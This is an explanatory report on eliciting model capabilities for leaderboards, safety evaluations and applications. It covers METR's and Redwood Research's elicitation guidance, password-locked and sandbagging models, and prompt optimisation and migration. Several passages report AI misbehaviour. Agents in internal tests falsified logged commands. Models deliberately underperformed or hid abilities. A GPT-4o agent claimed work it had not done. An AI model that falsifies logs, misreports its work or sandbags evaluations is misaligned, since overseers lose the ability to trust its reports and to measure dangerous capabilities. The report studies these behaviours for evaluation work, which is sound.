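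| Context and memory | What the model sees and what it keeps | Private reasoning kept; history summarised at 175,000 tokens |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions are available and how text becomes an action | Game moves only; the last action in the reply counts |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Full text of the system prompt |
| Sandboxing | Which files, networks and programs the agent can reach | No code execution and no internet |
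| Permission model | Which actions need approval | None; every legal move goes ahead |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and logs | Every frame, reply and move logged |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries, time limits and saved progress | Failed requests retried three times |

Judging by ARC Prize's description, nearly all the differences between the two harnesses it used for Astra are in the context and memory row. A results table that listed only "GPT-6 Astra, high" would omit the one entry that accounts for a 45-point difference.

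The record also gives the harness's name and version, the model's version, and which parts may change. For each run, it lists the starting configuration, any important changes during the run, and the final configuration and result. Recording the changes matters when agents alter their own surroundings. In PRO-LONG, for instance, Astra wrote a maze solver and then used it to play, so a description written before the run would have omitted that tool.

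Gertler and colleagues want the software to write this record somewhere the agent can't reach. They cite an investigation of internal tests at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents had made some logged commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all small.

The eight components are a proposal based mainly on experience with coding agents, so other kinds of test may need different ones. Companies may also refuse to publish details of a harness that gives them a commercial advantage. Gertler and colleagues suggest that leaderboards could require entrants to disclose these details, and that the public record need not include source code or private prompts.

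Even with a complete record, someone else may not get the same score with a provider adapter. The provider stores the hidden reasoning and compacts the conversation on its own servers, where outsiders can't inspect the process and it can change at any time. The standard harness is easier to rerun because ARC Prize publishes the code and the model's notes are visible, although a rerun still needs the original model to be available. Testers who use a provider's settings should therefore save every visible reply and action, so that others can check the scoring even if they can't repeat the run. They should also save token counts, because costs in dollars become hard to interpret as prices change.

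## How much elicitation does a safety evaluation need?

Safety evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or carry out a long harmful project alone. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A harness that suits a model badly lowers its leaderboard rank by a few places, and its developer has good reason to complain. In a safety evaluation, the same fault can make a dangerous model look harmless, and a developer who wants to release the model has less reason to look for it.

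To show that a model can do something, testers need one convincing success. To show that it can't, they have to rule out success under every set-up that someone might realistically try. As on any benchmark, the best score they find, S_found, is only a lower bound on the best possible score, S_max. If T is the score at which the ability becomes dangerous, a claim of safety needs

S_found ≤ S_max ≤ S_found + margin < T

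Only the second inequality needs an argument. If a model scores 20% and the danger level is 50%, the testers need reasons to think that nobody could gain 30 points with better prompts, tools or training. A weak prompt lowers S_found but not S_max, so the model looks safer even though the testers need a larger safety margin.

### From "we did not elicit it" to "the model cannot do it"

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the testers in this kind of evaluation as stand-ins for the people who might misuse a model, so the result is only as good as the testers are at getting dangerous work out of it. Concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed the test assumes, among other things, that the testers were skilled enough to elicit that ability.

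| Premise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real harm | The tasks are parts of the harmful project, or easier versions of them |
| The failures came from the model's limits | Someone read the transcripts and ruled out refusals, bugs and cut-off replies |
| The testers ran the tasks often enough | A confidence interval that lies wholly below the danger level |
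| The testers were at least as capable as the people they stand in for | A comparison of skills, money, time and access; a second team that fails to raise the score |
| The model did not perform below its ability | Fine-tuning on the task adds little |
| Later methods will not add more than the margin | Measured gains from past improvements; repeated tests |

All of them have to hold. A thousand runs with a poor prompt give a precise estimate of how the model behaves with that prompt, but they may not show what it can do with a better one.

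Testers easily underestimate how many runs they need. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt. Testers who try ten times will see only failures about 60% of the time. A user who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, and one is enough if the user can recognise it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, addresses the statistical part of this problem in an example protocol. Testers who want 95% confidence repeat all the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, correcting for stopping early. Otherwise, they treat the model as above the threshold.

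Redwood Research compares testers with users by imagining a team of 100 full-time contractors. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might use a model, and they can read the same published research. But they can't match everyone who works on open models. If the weights stay on a company's servers, testers can repeat the evaluation as elicitation methods improve, and the company can respond to a bad result. Nobody can recall weights after a public release, so the safety margin must then allow for years of elicitation work by other people.

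A model may also perform poorly on tasks it is able to do. It may avoid harmful tasks, imitate how a person would answer when another approach would work better, or underperform deliberately. Testers can deal with much of this by prompting a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research argues that such training may not correct underperformance confined to a few important tasks, in which case testers need to fine-tune the model on the task itself.

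### How testers look for missed abilities

A benchmark is usually just a data set, METR's Beth Barnes said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), whereas a safety evaluation needs a protocol for running it. METR (2024) set out such a protocol in its guidelines for capability elicitation, mainly with agents on long computer tasks in mind:

1. Give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best harness available. That harness must at least allow chain of thought, access to a command line and some way to manage long histories.
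2. Run the model on development tasks, find the most important causes of failure and fix them. Continue until no easily fixable failures remain and the testers have dealt with either every major cause or the five biggest.
3. Run the model on separate test tasks. Where an easily fixable failure appears, repair it and run the task again, or count the run as a success.
4. Read every test run that fell short of the best score and write down why.
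5. Report the results, along with any warning signs.

Step 3 would be cheating on an ordinary benchmark, because the testers intervene after seeing the test results. METR allows it for "spurious" failures, which a small fix would remove on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Testers must not fix "real" failures at this stage, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are failures between these two kinds. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could hurt it on other tasks. Testers can either repair these failures during the test or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept whatever remains.

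How testers count refusals and crashes can change the result a lot. Suppose a model completes 10 of 40 test tasks, refuses six and crashes on four because of a bug. Its raw score is 25%, but it scores 50% if the testers count the refusals and crashes as successes. If they repaired the faults and reran the tests, the score would probably fall in between. For an upper bound, 50% is the safer figure, and a developer who finds it too pessimistic can repair the faults and rerun the tests.

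So much discretion invites abuse, and METR's safeguards mostly protect against scores that are too low. Testers may not lower the total by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. Before they drop a task because the model memorised it, they need specific evidence beyond a surprisingly high score. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

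METR designed the whole evaluation for a small team to complete in about a month with a few million dollars. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR acknowledged that the estimate can be too high or too low if testers misclassify failures.

METR's protocol gives each task a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. But a generous budget helps only if the agent uses it. In *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, agents with larger budgets used more in total but a smaller share of their budget. Testers should therefore record how much of the budget each run used, since an agent that stops with 90% left may not have reached the limit of its ability.

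METR's guidelines help testers decide whether they have tried hard enough to support a safety claim, while the UK AI Security Institute's checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is mostly about finding out whether a particular method works. Researchers following it establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They keep test material out of development and account for differences between training and test tasks. They also fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting methods that might help, including chain of thought. The institute's staff report failed methods as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

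### How large should the margin be?

METR's example protocol adds a margin to the measured score to allow for later improvements before comparing it with the danger level. To estimate this margin, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30% with the same simple harness, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

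The experiment is good evidence against testing a base model and assuming that a modest margin will account for the capability that the test misses, but it is weaker evidence that an 8-point margin is enough for a model that already follows instructions. METR used a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface. Two popular open-source agent harnesses also did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so an outside team could easily have started from a lower score. On ARC-AGI-3, two general memory settings later added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's public score.

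Even a gain of 8 points can matter when testers convert success rates into the length of task a model can handle. METR groups tasks by how long they take a skilled person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one below. It adds up the success rates at all levels to get a number L, and calculates

H = 4^L / 60

where H is the "horizon" in hours. In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on all tasks of a few minutes, 94% of those of several minutes, 80% of those under an hour, 50% of those lasting a few hours and 10% of day-long ones. L is then 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours. If better elicitation added 8 points at each of the last three levels, L would rise by 0.24 and the horizon would grow by 40%, to 2.4 hours.

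A different way to express the margin is in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain of an elicitation method as

gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the compute needed to train another model that scores as well without the method as the first does with it. Suppose chain of thought raises a model's test score from 40% to 55%. If a model without chain of thought would need eight times as much training compute to score 55%, the gain is 8.

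One of their real examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the largest GPT-3 model on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. The table gives some of their other estimates.

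| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; less elsewhere | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| An agent that searches and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |

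The measure helps with planning because developers know how much compute they used. If they expect later methods to improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, they can introduce safeguards when a model reaches a tenth of the compute at which they expect danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the capability level that looks hazardous.

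The measure is unreliable as a precise margin, though. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and most of their estimates are lower bounds from other people's papers. The UK institute's protocol describes the benefits of elicitation as comparable to five to twenty times more training compute, but gains can be larger. They also depend on the task. The training that produced InstructGPT was equivalent to over 3,900 times more training compute for following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Gains from two methods may not multiply, and the figure for a small model may not apply to a large one. Testers can't add the gain from chain of thought to a reasoning model's ordinary score, because that score already includes it.

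### Prompting and fine-tuning when an ability is hidden

To test whether elicitation finds a model's hidden abilities, researchers need models whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measures what the model can do, and the researchers then tried to recover that score without it.

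The main tests covered 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 faulty programs whose mistakes the model had to explain, and 15,439 MMLU questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution. On the faulty programs, fine-tuning on the reference explanations never fully restored the score the models reached with the password, no matter how many explanations were used.

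The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, often left a large gap that adding more didn't close. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and is trained on feedback about which are correct. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

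Greenblatt and colleagues found that solved examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough to unlock their model on MMLU. This result is a poor test of prompting in general, because they had trained that model to answer badly even after a correct example. They also made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, so a prompt that unlocked one would be only weak evidence that prompting works in general.

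*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a better comparison of the two methods. One team prepared five models, making two of them perform below their ability, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team prompted the models with solved examples and with sixteen system prompts, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses. It later fine-tuned models on one correct answer from the task under test.

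The models with hidden abilities were Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, and Oak, which underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. Prompting improved Cedar less than it improved some models without hidden abilities. It raised Oak's puzzle score by 8 points, while the password raised it by 13, so the best prompt the team found recovered less than two-thirds of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised Cedar's score above its password score on every task, and in a later experiment it raised Oak's puzzle score by about 35 points.

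Oak's 35-point gain is nearly three times what its password unlocked, so fine-tuning must have brought out or taught something more. Two models that were not hiding any abilities also gained 10 points on some tests. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. The team also picked the stage of training with the highest test score, which favours lucky results. These problems make fine-tuning a poor way to find out whether a model was hiding abilities, but they matter less for an upper bound, since they push the estimate up.

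The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task as the test. Training Oak on a reasoning problem improved its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its security score. A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless tasks and then tests it on a dangerous one may therefore fail to detect its ability to do the dangerous task.

Both hidden-ability models came from the same Llama model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked in this way may be easier to recover than ones hidden for other reasons. Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research, and imitating another model's answers can disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working. Redwood Research notes that agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them on human demonstrations could also make them worse. Even so, testers who are allowed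 to fine-tune should do so before claiming that a model lacks an ability. Testers who can only send prompts should limit their claim to what prompting can reach.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes elicitation a formal commitment for developers that sign it. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers can also show compliance in other ways. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules covered new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

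Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. Their methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way signatories expect others to use it. Possible measures include more computation per answer, tools, better harnesses, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

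*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows less effort in some cases. Signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. A developer could reasonably use this exception for a small model that fails far easier tasks than the dangerous one, but using it for a leading model because the model scored low with a plain prompt would be circular.

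A developer can nominally meet such a standard without giving readers enough detail to judge the effort. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute lists flexible token limits in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and scores for at least one success in five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all five 77% of the time. A useful report would also give the number of prompts the testers tried, the hours they spent, whether they fine-tuned the model and how much the score was still rising when they stopped. METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework, based on the code, that combines state-of-the-art elicitation with safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

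### Does maximal elicitation overstate the risk?

Few criminals have a team of machine-learning engineers, a version of the model that never refuses and a large computing budget. Testers who use all three may find an ability that no likely user could elicit. The developer may then needlessly delay or restrict a useful product. Counting every spurious failure as a success exaggerates the risk further.

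Elicitation effort should match what plausible users could manage, which is also the standard in the EU code. The UK institute considers different malicious actors' ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and their computing power. If people can reach a model only through a chat window, testers can reasonably concentrate on prompts, repeated attempts and ways around refusals. If customers can build their own harnesses or fine-tune the model, testers have to do so too.

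For a model with public weights, near-maximal elicitation is a realistic standard. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computing to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million and found that fine-tuning sometimes cost less than 0.01% as much as pretraining. At that rate, fine-tuning a model of GPT-4's size would cost under $5,000, which many individuals could afford. The same standard applies to a company's private model if thieves could plausibly steal it.

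Matching testers' effort to users' effort is hard because a few testers have to stand in for what may be millions of people. One user in a million may find a prompt that the testers missed and publish it for everyone to use. Giving testers some advantages over ordinary users, such as a model that doesn't refuse, partly makes up for their small number. Developers should report both the score with those advantages and the score for the product as sold, so that readers can see how much of the safety depends on safeguards and how much on the model's limits. Neither score measures how much more harm people could do with the model than without it. Researchers can measure that only with an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't.

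How cautious the estimate should be also depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. METR suggests that developers often respond by pausing and running a more thorough evaluation before paying for expensive protections, so a false alarm has milder consequences. But it warns that a developer under commercial pressure could design that evaluation to get the result it wants, so independent experts should examine the new evaluation.

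## How should someone building an application use these methods?

Someone building an application can choose the prompt and usually needs a model to do one task well. Most public leaderboards give every model the same prompt and average over many tasks, so the top-ranked model may not suit a particular task, such as routing support requests. Sadjoli and colleagues, from the software company SAP and Stanford University, measured how much a ranking changes when each model gets its own prompt.

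### How five models changed places

The study tested five models from 2024, whose names had to be kept confidential. A, B and C are closed commercial models, while D and E are open models with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. Three of the eight datasets are public, and the other five come from SAP's own business.

For every model and dataset, TextGrad rewrote the instructions, with GPT-4o as the critic. On the public datasets, Sadjoli and colleagues also used MIPRO to choose both instructions and solved examples. They then compared the order of the models before and after with Kendall's tau:

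τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order, −1 if every pair swaps, and 0 if half swap. Ties need a small correction.

In one SAP dataset, the model plays a consultant who answers questions about the company's products. The order was C, A, D, E, B with the original prompt and E, A, B, D, C with the optimised prompts. Three pairs kept their order (A above D, A above B and E above B) and the other seven swapped, so τ = (3 − 7) / 10 = −0.40.

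| Dataset | Test questions | τ, new instructions | τ, new instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Routing requests | 158 | 0.95 | not run |
| Questions about documentation | 61 | 0.53 | not run |
| Product consultancy | 74 | −0.40 | not run |
| Database queries | 56 | 0.00 | not run |
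| Data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 | not run |
| Mean | | 0.23 | 0.36 |

A tau of 0.23 means that about six in ten pairs of models kept their order, not much better than the five expected by chance.

Some of these changes are clearly real, but they reflect answer formats more than ability. The GSM8K scorer took the last number in each reply, so when model D correctly concluded that Tom had 91 trees left after 10 years, the scorer recorded 10. The optimised prompt told D to put its final answer at the end, and D rose from joint third place (81.3%) to first (93.0%). D had already scored 92.0% with ordinary solved examples and no optimisation. On the delivery notes, model B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, at least partly because the new prompt stopped it from returning empty values.

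Other changes in ranking may be noise. On OpenbookQA, four of the five models started within 2.4 points of one another, and two equally good models will swap places half the time. In the consultancy test, GPT-4o rated each answer from one to five, and E's lead over A after optimisation was three rating points in total across 74 answers. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, so it is unknown how much the order would change between two searches with the same method. They used two optimisers and one critic, and tested no reasoning models. The 56 database requests in the test included the ones used for tuning. The study is good evidence that a shared prompt can mislead a builder, but 0.23 is a poor estimate of how much today's rankings would change.

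Tau also doesn't measure how much performance a builder would lose by trusting the original ranking. In the consultancy test, a firm that chose C and kept the original prompt would get a score of 68.2%, about three points lower than E scored with its optimised prompt. In the routing test, B and C tied for first with the original prompt. After optimisation, B was ahead by one request, so the firm could have chosen either.

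### Build the test before the prompt

SAP's routing task can illustrate the whole procedure. An assistant must assign each request to one of three categories: actions on the user's own account or data, questions answerable from documentation, and requests for business figures.

The firm should collect real cases from its own logs, including misspelt requests and ones that ask for two things at once. Tidier made-up cases may not measure the same skill. For example, Lesort and colleagues found that prompts that had improved models' scores on chess puzzles did not clearly improve the average quality of their moves in play against a chess engine.

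Someone then has to label the cases, which often exposes unclear rules. SAP's prompt labels "Can I charge travel costs to the staffing list entry" as a documentation question and "Can I get reimbursed for a gift I bought for a client?" as an action. A new employee might well put both in the same category. The firm should either write down the rule that separates them or correct a label, because no prompt can make a model reliably match inconsistent labels.

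When one category of request is much more common than the others, average accuracy across categories is a better metric than overall accuracy. Suppose 70% of requests are documentation questions. A router that sends every request to the documentation has an overall accuracy of 70%. If the firm averages the accuracy of the three categories instead, the same router scores (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33%.

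*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this. It recommends scoring a system that does nothing before trusting a metric, and rejecting the metric if that system wins. The recommendation came from the researchers' own tests of an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, in which an empty translation beat the agent on every main metric they had published until then. One metric compared the output of the old and new code and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code.

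A model's report of its own success is no better as a metric. In another of their tests, an agent running on GPT-4o changed nothing in 27 of 49 support tasks, but reported doing the work in about 14 of those 27.

A router's answers are easy to check against labels, but an application that writes free text may need a model as a judge. The builder should then measure how often the judge is wrong. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, did this at Verint, a company whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. On the company's own test questions, their best judge accepted about 90% of the right answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. If p is the true share of right answers,

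share accepted = 0.905 × p + 0.375 × (1 − p)

so a difference of 5 points in the share accepted implies a true difference of 5 / (0.905 − 0.375), or about 9 points. The error rates are themselves estimates from a small sample, so Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this correction that carries the uncertainty through to the final comparison.

**Split the data.** SAP used 735 requests for training, 157 for validation and 158 for the final test. Near-identical requests should go into the same part, or the test will reward a prompt that has memorised them. The size of the test set limits what the builder can learn. If two prompts give different results on a share d of n cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

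√(d / n)

If only one of the two prompts is right on 5% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.8 points with 158 cases and 0.7 points with 1,000. The largest gain from optimisation in SAP's routing test was 1.9 points, or three requests. Even if the new prompt fixed three requests and broke none, three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

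### Add one thing at a time

**A good first step is to run a plain zero-shot prompt on several models.** The prompt should name the categories, define them and specify the form of the answer. Trying another model takes minutes and may help more than rewording the prompt. Grynets and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts messages by what the sender wants, running the original and rewritten category descriptions five times each on the same 40 messages.

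| Model | Accuracy with original wording | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 89.7% | +4.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3% | −3.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.1% | none |

They conclude that the rewrite was a workaround for a weak model rather than a better description. The evidence that it helped one model and hurt the other is thin, since each change is fewer than two messages in 40. Under their noise rule, a difference must be larger than the sum of the two prompts' ranges over repeated runs, and only the 4.6-point gain passed. The rule is very strict, so the 3.4-point loss could still be real. But repeated runs on the same messages can't show how the rewrite would do on different ones. The advice to try another model first has better support, because switching from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 with the original wording gained 7.4 points.

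The builder should read a model's failed outputs before dropping it. In the SAP study, the eventual winners on GSM8K and product consultancy had started in joint third and fourth place, so a shortlist of the top two would have missed both. A model that chooses the wrong category may be unsuited to the task, but one that writes "This is a documentation question" instead of the category's name needs only a clearer instruction or a more tolerant parser.

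**The next step is to add reasoning.** A model without built-in reasoning can be asked to write a sentence or two before giving the category, and a reasoning model can be run at a higher effort setting. Routing involves little calculation, so the gain may be small, and reasoning can have side effects. At Verint, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the share of answers with unwanted phrases such as "according to the sources" from 2.1% to 7.5% on the company's own questions, and Casey and colleagues left reasoning off.

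**The next step is to add examples.** The most useful ones are close to the boundary between categories, like the travel and gift requests. These can help even a reasoning model, though ordinary worked examples may hurt its performance. Examples can also fix formatting. Qwen3-32B had trouble with the XML format that Verint's product requires until Casey and colleagues added correctly formatted answers to the prompt.

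**Developers should try an optimiser last** and read the prompt it returns. The prompt that TextGrad produced for model A on SAP's routing task included instructions to reply with only the category name and, later, to add a brief explanation whenever possible. It also included an instruction to ask for more information if a request was unclear. Software that expects one of three words can't use a reply that contains an explanation or a question. The prompt still scored three requests higher than the original, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

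**Stop when the gain no longer covers the tokens and the delay.** A change is worth keeping if

gain in accuracy × cost of a wrong answer > extra token cost + extra seconds × cost of a second's wait

Suppose a misrouted request costs the firm $1 in staff time, and each second a customer waits in a live chat costs a tenth of a cent. At the prices that Lesort and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Luna, the changes below would have to raise accuracy by at least the amounts shown to pay for themselves. The examples take 1,816 tokens, as MIPROv2's did in the HELM experiment, and the reasoning takes 1,529 tokens and 20 seconds, about what Luna needed per chess move. The table excludes the time needed to read a longer prompt.

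| Change | Extra token cost per request | Gain needed in live chat | Gain needed for email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add solved examples | $0.0004 | 0.04 points | 0.04 points |
| Add long reasoning | $0.0018 | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |

At these low prices, token cost is seldom a reason to stop. Delay can be a reason in a live chat but hardly matters for email. A test of 158 requests cannot detect a gain of 0.04 points, so the builder will usually be unable to detect further gains before the budget runs out. At that point the simpler prompt is the better choice, because people can read and maintain it.

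The builder can also try shortening the prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed as much text as possible from few-shot prompts for older open models. Many of the shortened prompts still worked, both on the model they were shortened for and on others, but the very short ones often failed on the others.

### Comparing the finalists

When two or three models remain, a single score is a poor basis for choosing. Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM propose profiling each model instead. They run models inside small working versions of an application and record each measurement with the dataset version, the settings and the number of runs. Their software does not compare results from different settings, and it leaves an unmeasured quality blank instead of counting it as zero. It first removes models that fail a hard requirement, then any model that is worse than another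 on at least one measure and better on none.

They used this approach to choose a model for a chatbot that answers questions from documentation. They tested nine models in a first round, then ran three of them 15 times each.

| Model | Average correctness | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.995 | 11.6 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.989 | 9.8 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 14.0 seconds |

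Terra and Haiku were both more accurate and faster than Gemini, which rules Gemini out. The team chose Terra, but its lead in accuracy over Haiku could easily be chance (p = 0.29), and the runs covered only five scenarios. A firm whose customers are waiting for a reply could reasonably choose Haiku for its speed.

Profiling is more work than reading a leaderboard, and it is mostly worthwhile for firms that choose models often. A firm with a single router can get most of the benefit from a spreadsheet of accuracy per category, response time, cost and number of unreadable replies.

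### Does a tuned prompt work on another model?

A prompt optimised for one model often improves another model's performance, but not reliably enough to skip a test. Lesort and colleagues took the best optimised chess prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 scored higher than the plain prompt, 16 scored lower and two stayed the same.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from the prompt tuned for it, but that prompt was among the worst to reuse on other models, lowering the scores of five of the seven. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, improved the scores of all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimiser achieved on average when tuning prompts for DeepSeek directly.

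Other studies also found mixed results. Prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) moved two optimised versions of a system from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B. Both had worked on Qwen, but on Gemma one kept an advantage in nearly every set-up while the other mostly did worse than the starting version. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that the effect of moving a prompt between two models can depend on the direction. With a borrowed prompt, models still gave the same answer as with their own original prompt about 90% of the time.

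Model size explains some of this. *PMPO* (2025) tested prompts on puzzles about following directions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 77.2% with a prompt tuned for itself and 58.4% with one tuned for a 32-billion-parameter model, possibly because it handled the longer instructions poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, however, scored 86.0% with the larger model's prompt and 80.0% with its own. A builder who moves to a smaller model to save money should therefore expect more trouble reusing prompts than one who moves to a larger model.

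Tuning can also make the larger model unnecessary. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a tuned prompt brought a cheaper "Flash" model to 91% on a bracket-matching task, where the larger "Pro" model scored 72.5% with a plain prompt. The same tuned prompt raised Pro only to 80%. This is one task, but the result is a good reason to keep considering a cheaper model until after tuning.

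For the router, a prompt that defines the three categories clearly will probably work on most models. A prompt full of corrections for one model's habits, such as "never choose analytics just because a request contains a number", is more likely to cause new mistakes on a model without those habits. The builder should test the old prompt and a plain one on the validation cases with the new model and keep whichever does better.

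### When the provider retires the model

*AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so builders may have to switch models even if they don't want to. It advises treating a change of model as a full software release and retesting every prompt, since one request may pass through a safety check, a classifier and an answer writer, each with its own prompt.

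Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe such a change at Tursio, whose software turns business questions into database searches. With the old prompts, the share of tests passed fell from 100% on GPT-4-32k to 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 often left out steps that were only implied in the prompt, such as sorting results by date when a user asked for a trend. The team rewrote the failing prompts with explicit rules and examples until all the tests passed again, so the new 100% is little evidence of how well the prompts work on new questions. Their procedure does include a separate set of 110 questions drawn from customers' use, which they run before the ordinary tests.

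Providers' advice can help builders find the cause of such failures. In its guide to GPT-4.1, as quoted by Tripathi and colleagues, OpenAI warned that the model followed instructions more closely than its predecessors and inferred fewer unstated rules. OpenAI recommended starting with the role and goal, then giving instructions, reasoning steps, output format, examples and context, and ending with a request to think step by step. That guide dates from 2025, so builders should look up the one for the exact model version they use and treat its advice as another candidate to test.

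Following such advice made little difference at Verint. Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, and several newer models gave more correct answers than Haiku had with essentially the same prompt. They then tried to improve the prompt for one of these models, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, using Amazon's prompting guidance, its optimisation tool and MIPROv2. None of these methods produced a prompt that was clearly better on both test sets. One MIPROv2 prompt raised correctness by about 8 points on the company's questions, but the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 2.1% to 7.5%, and the gain did not appear on HotpotQA.

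Tursio needed new prompts and Verint did not, perhaps because Tursio's software depends on exact column names and formats, whereas a written answer can vary and still be right. The router is between the two, because its output has to be one of three words but nothing else about the reply matters.

Replacing a model can also break code outside the prompt. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined code changes in open-source applications whose models had been retired. Sometimes the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted, such as the temperature, so developers had to change more than the model's name. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the application had failed silently because its error handling replaced the provider's error message with an apology, an empty result or a fixed answer, such as "Golden Retriever" in an app that identified dog breeds.

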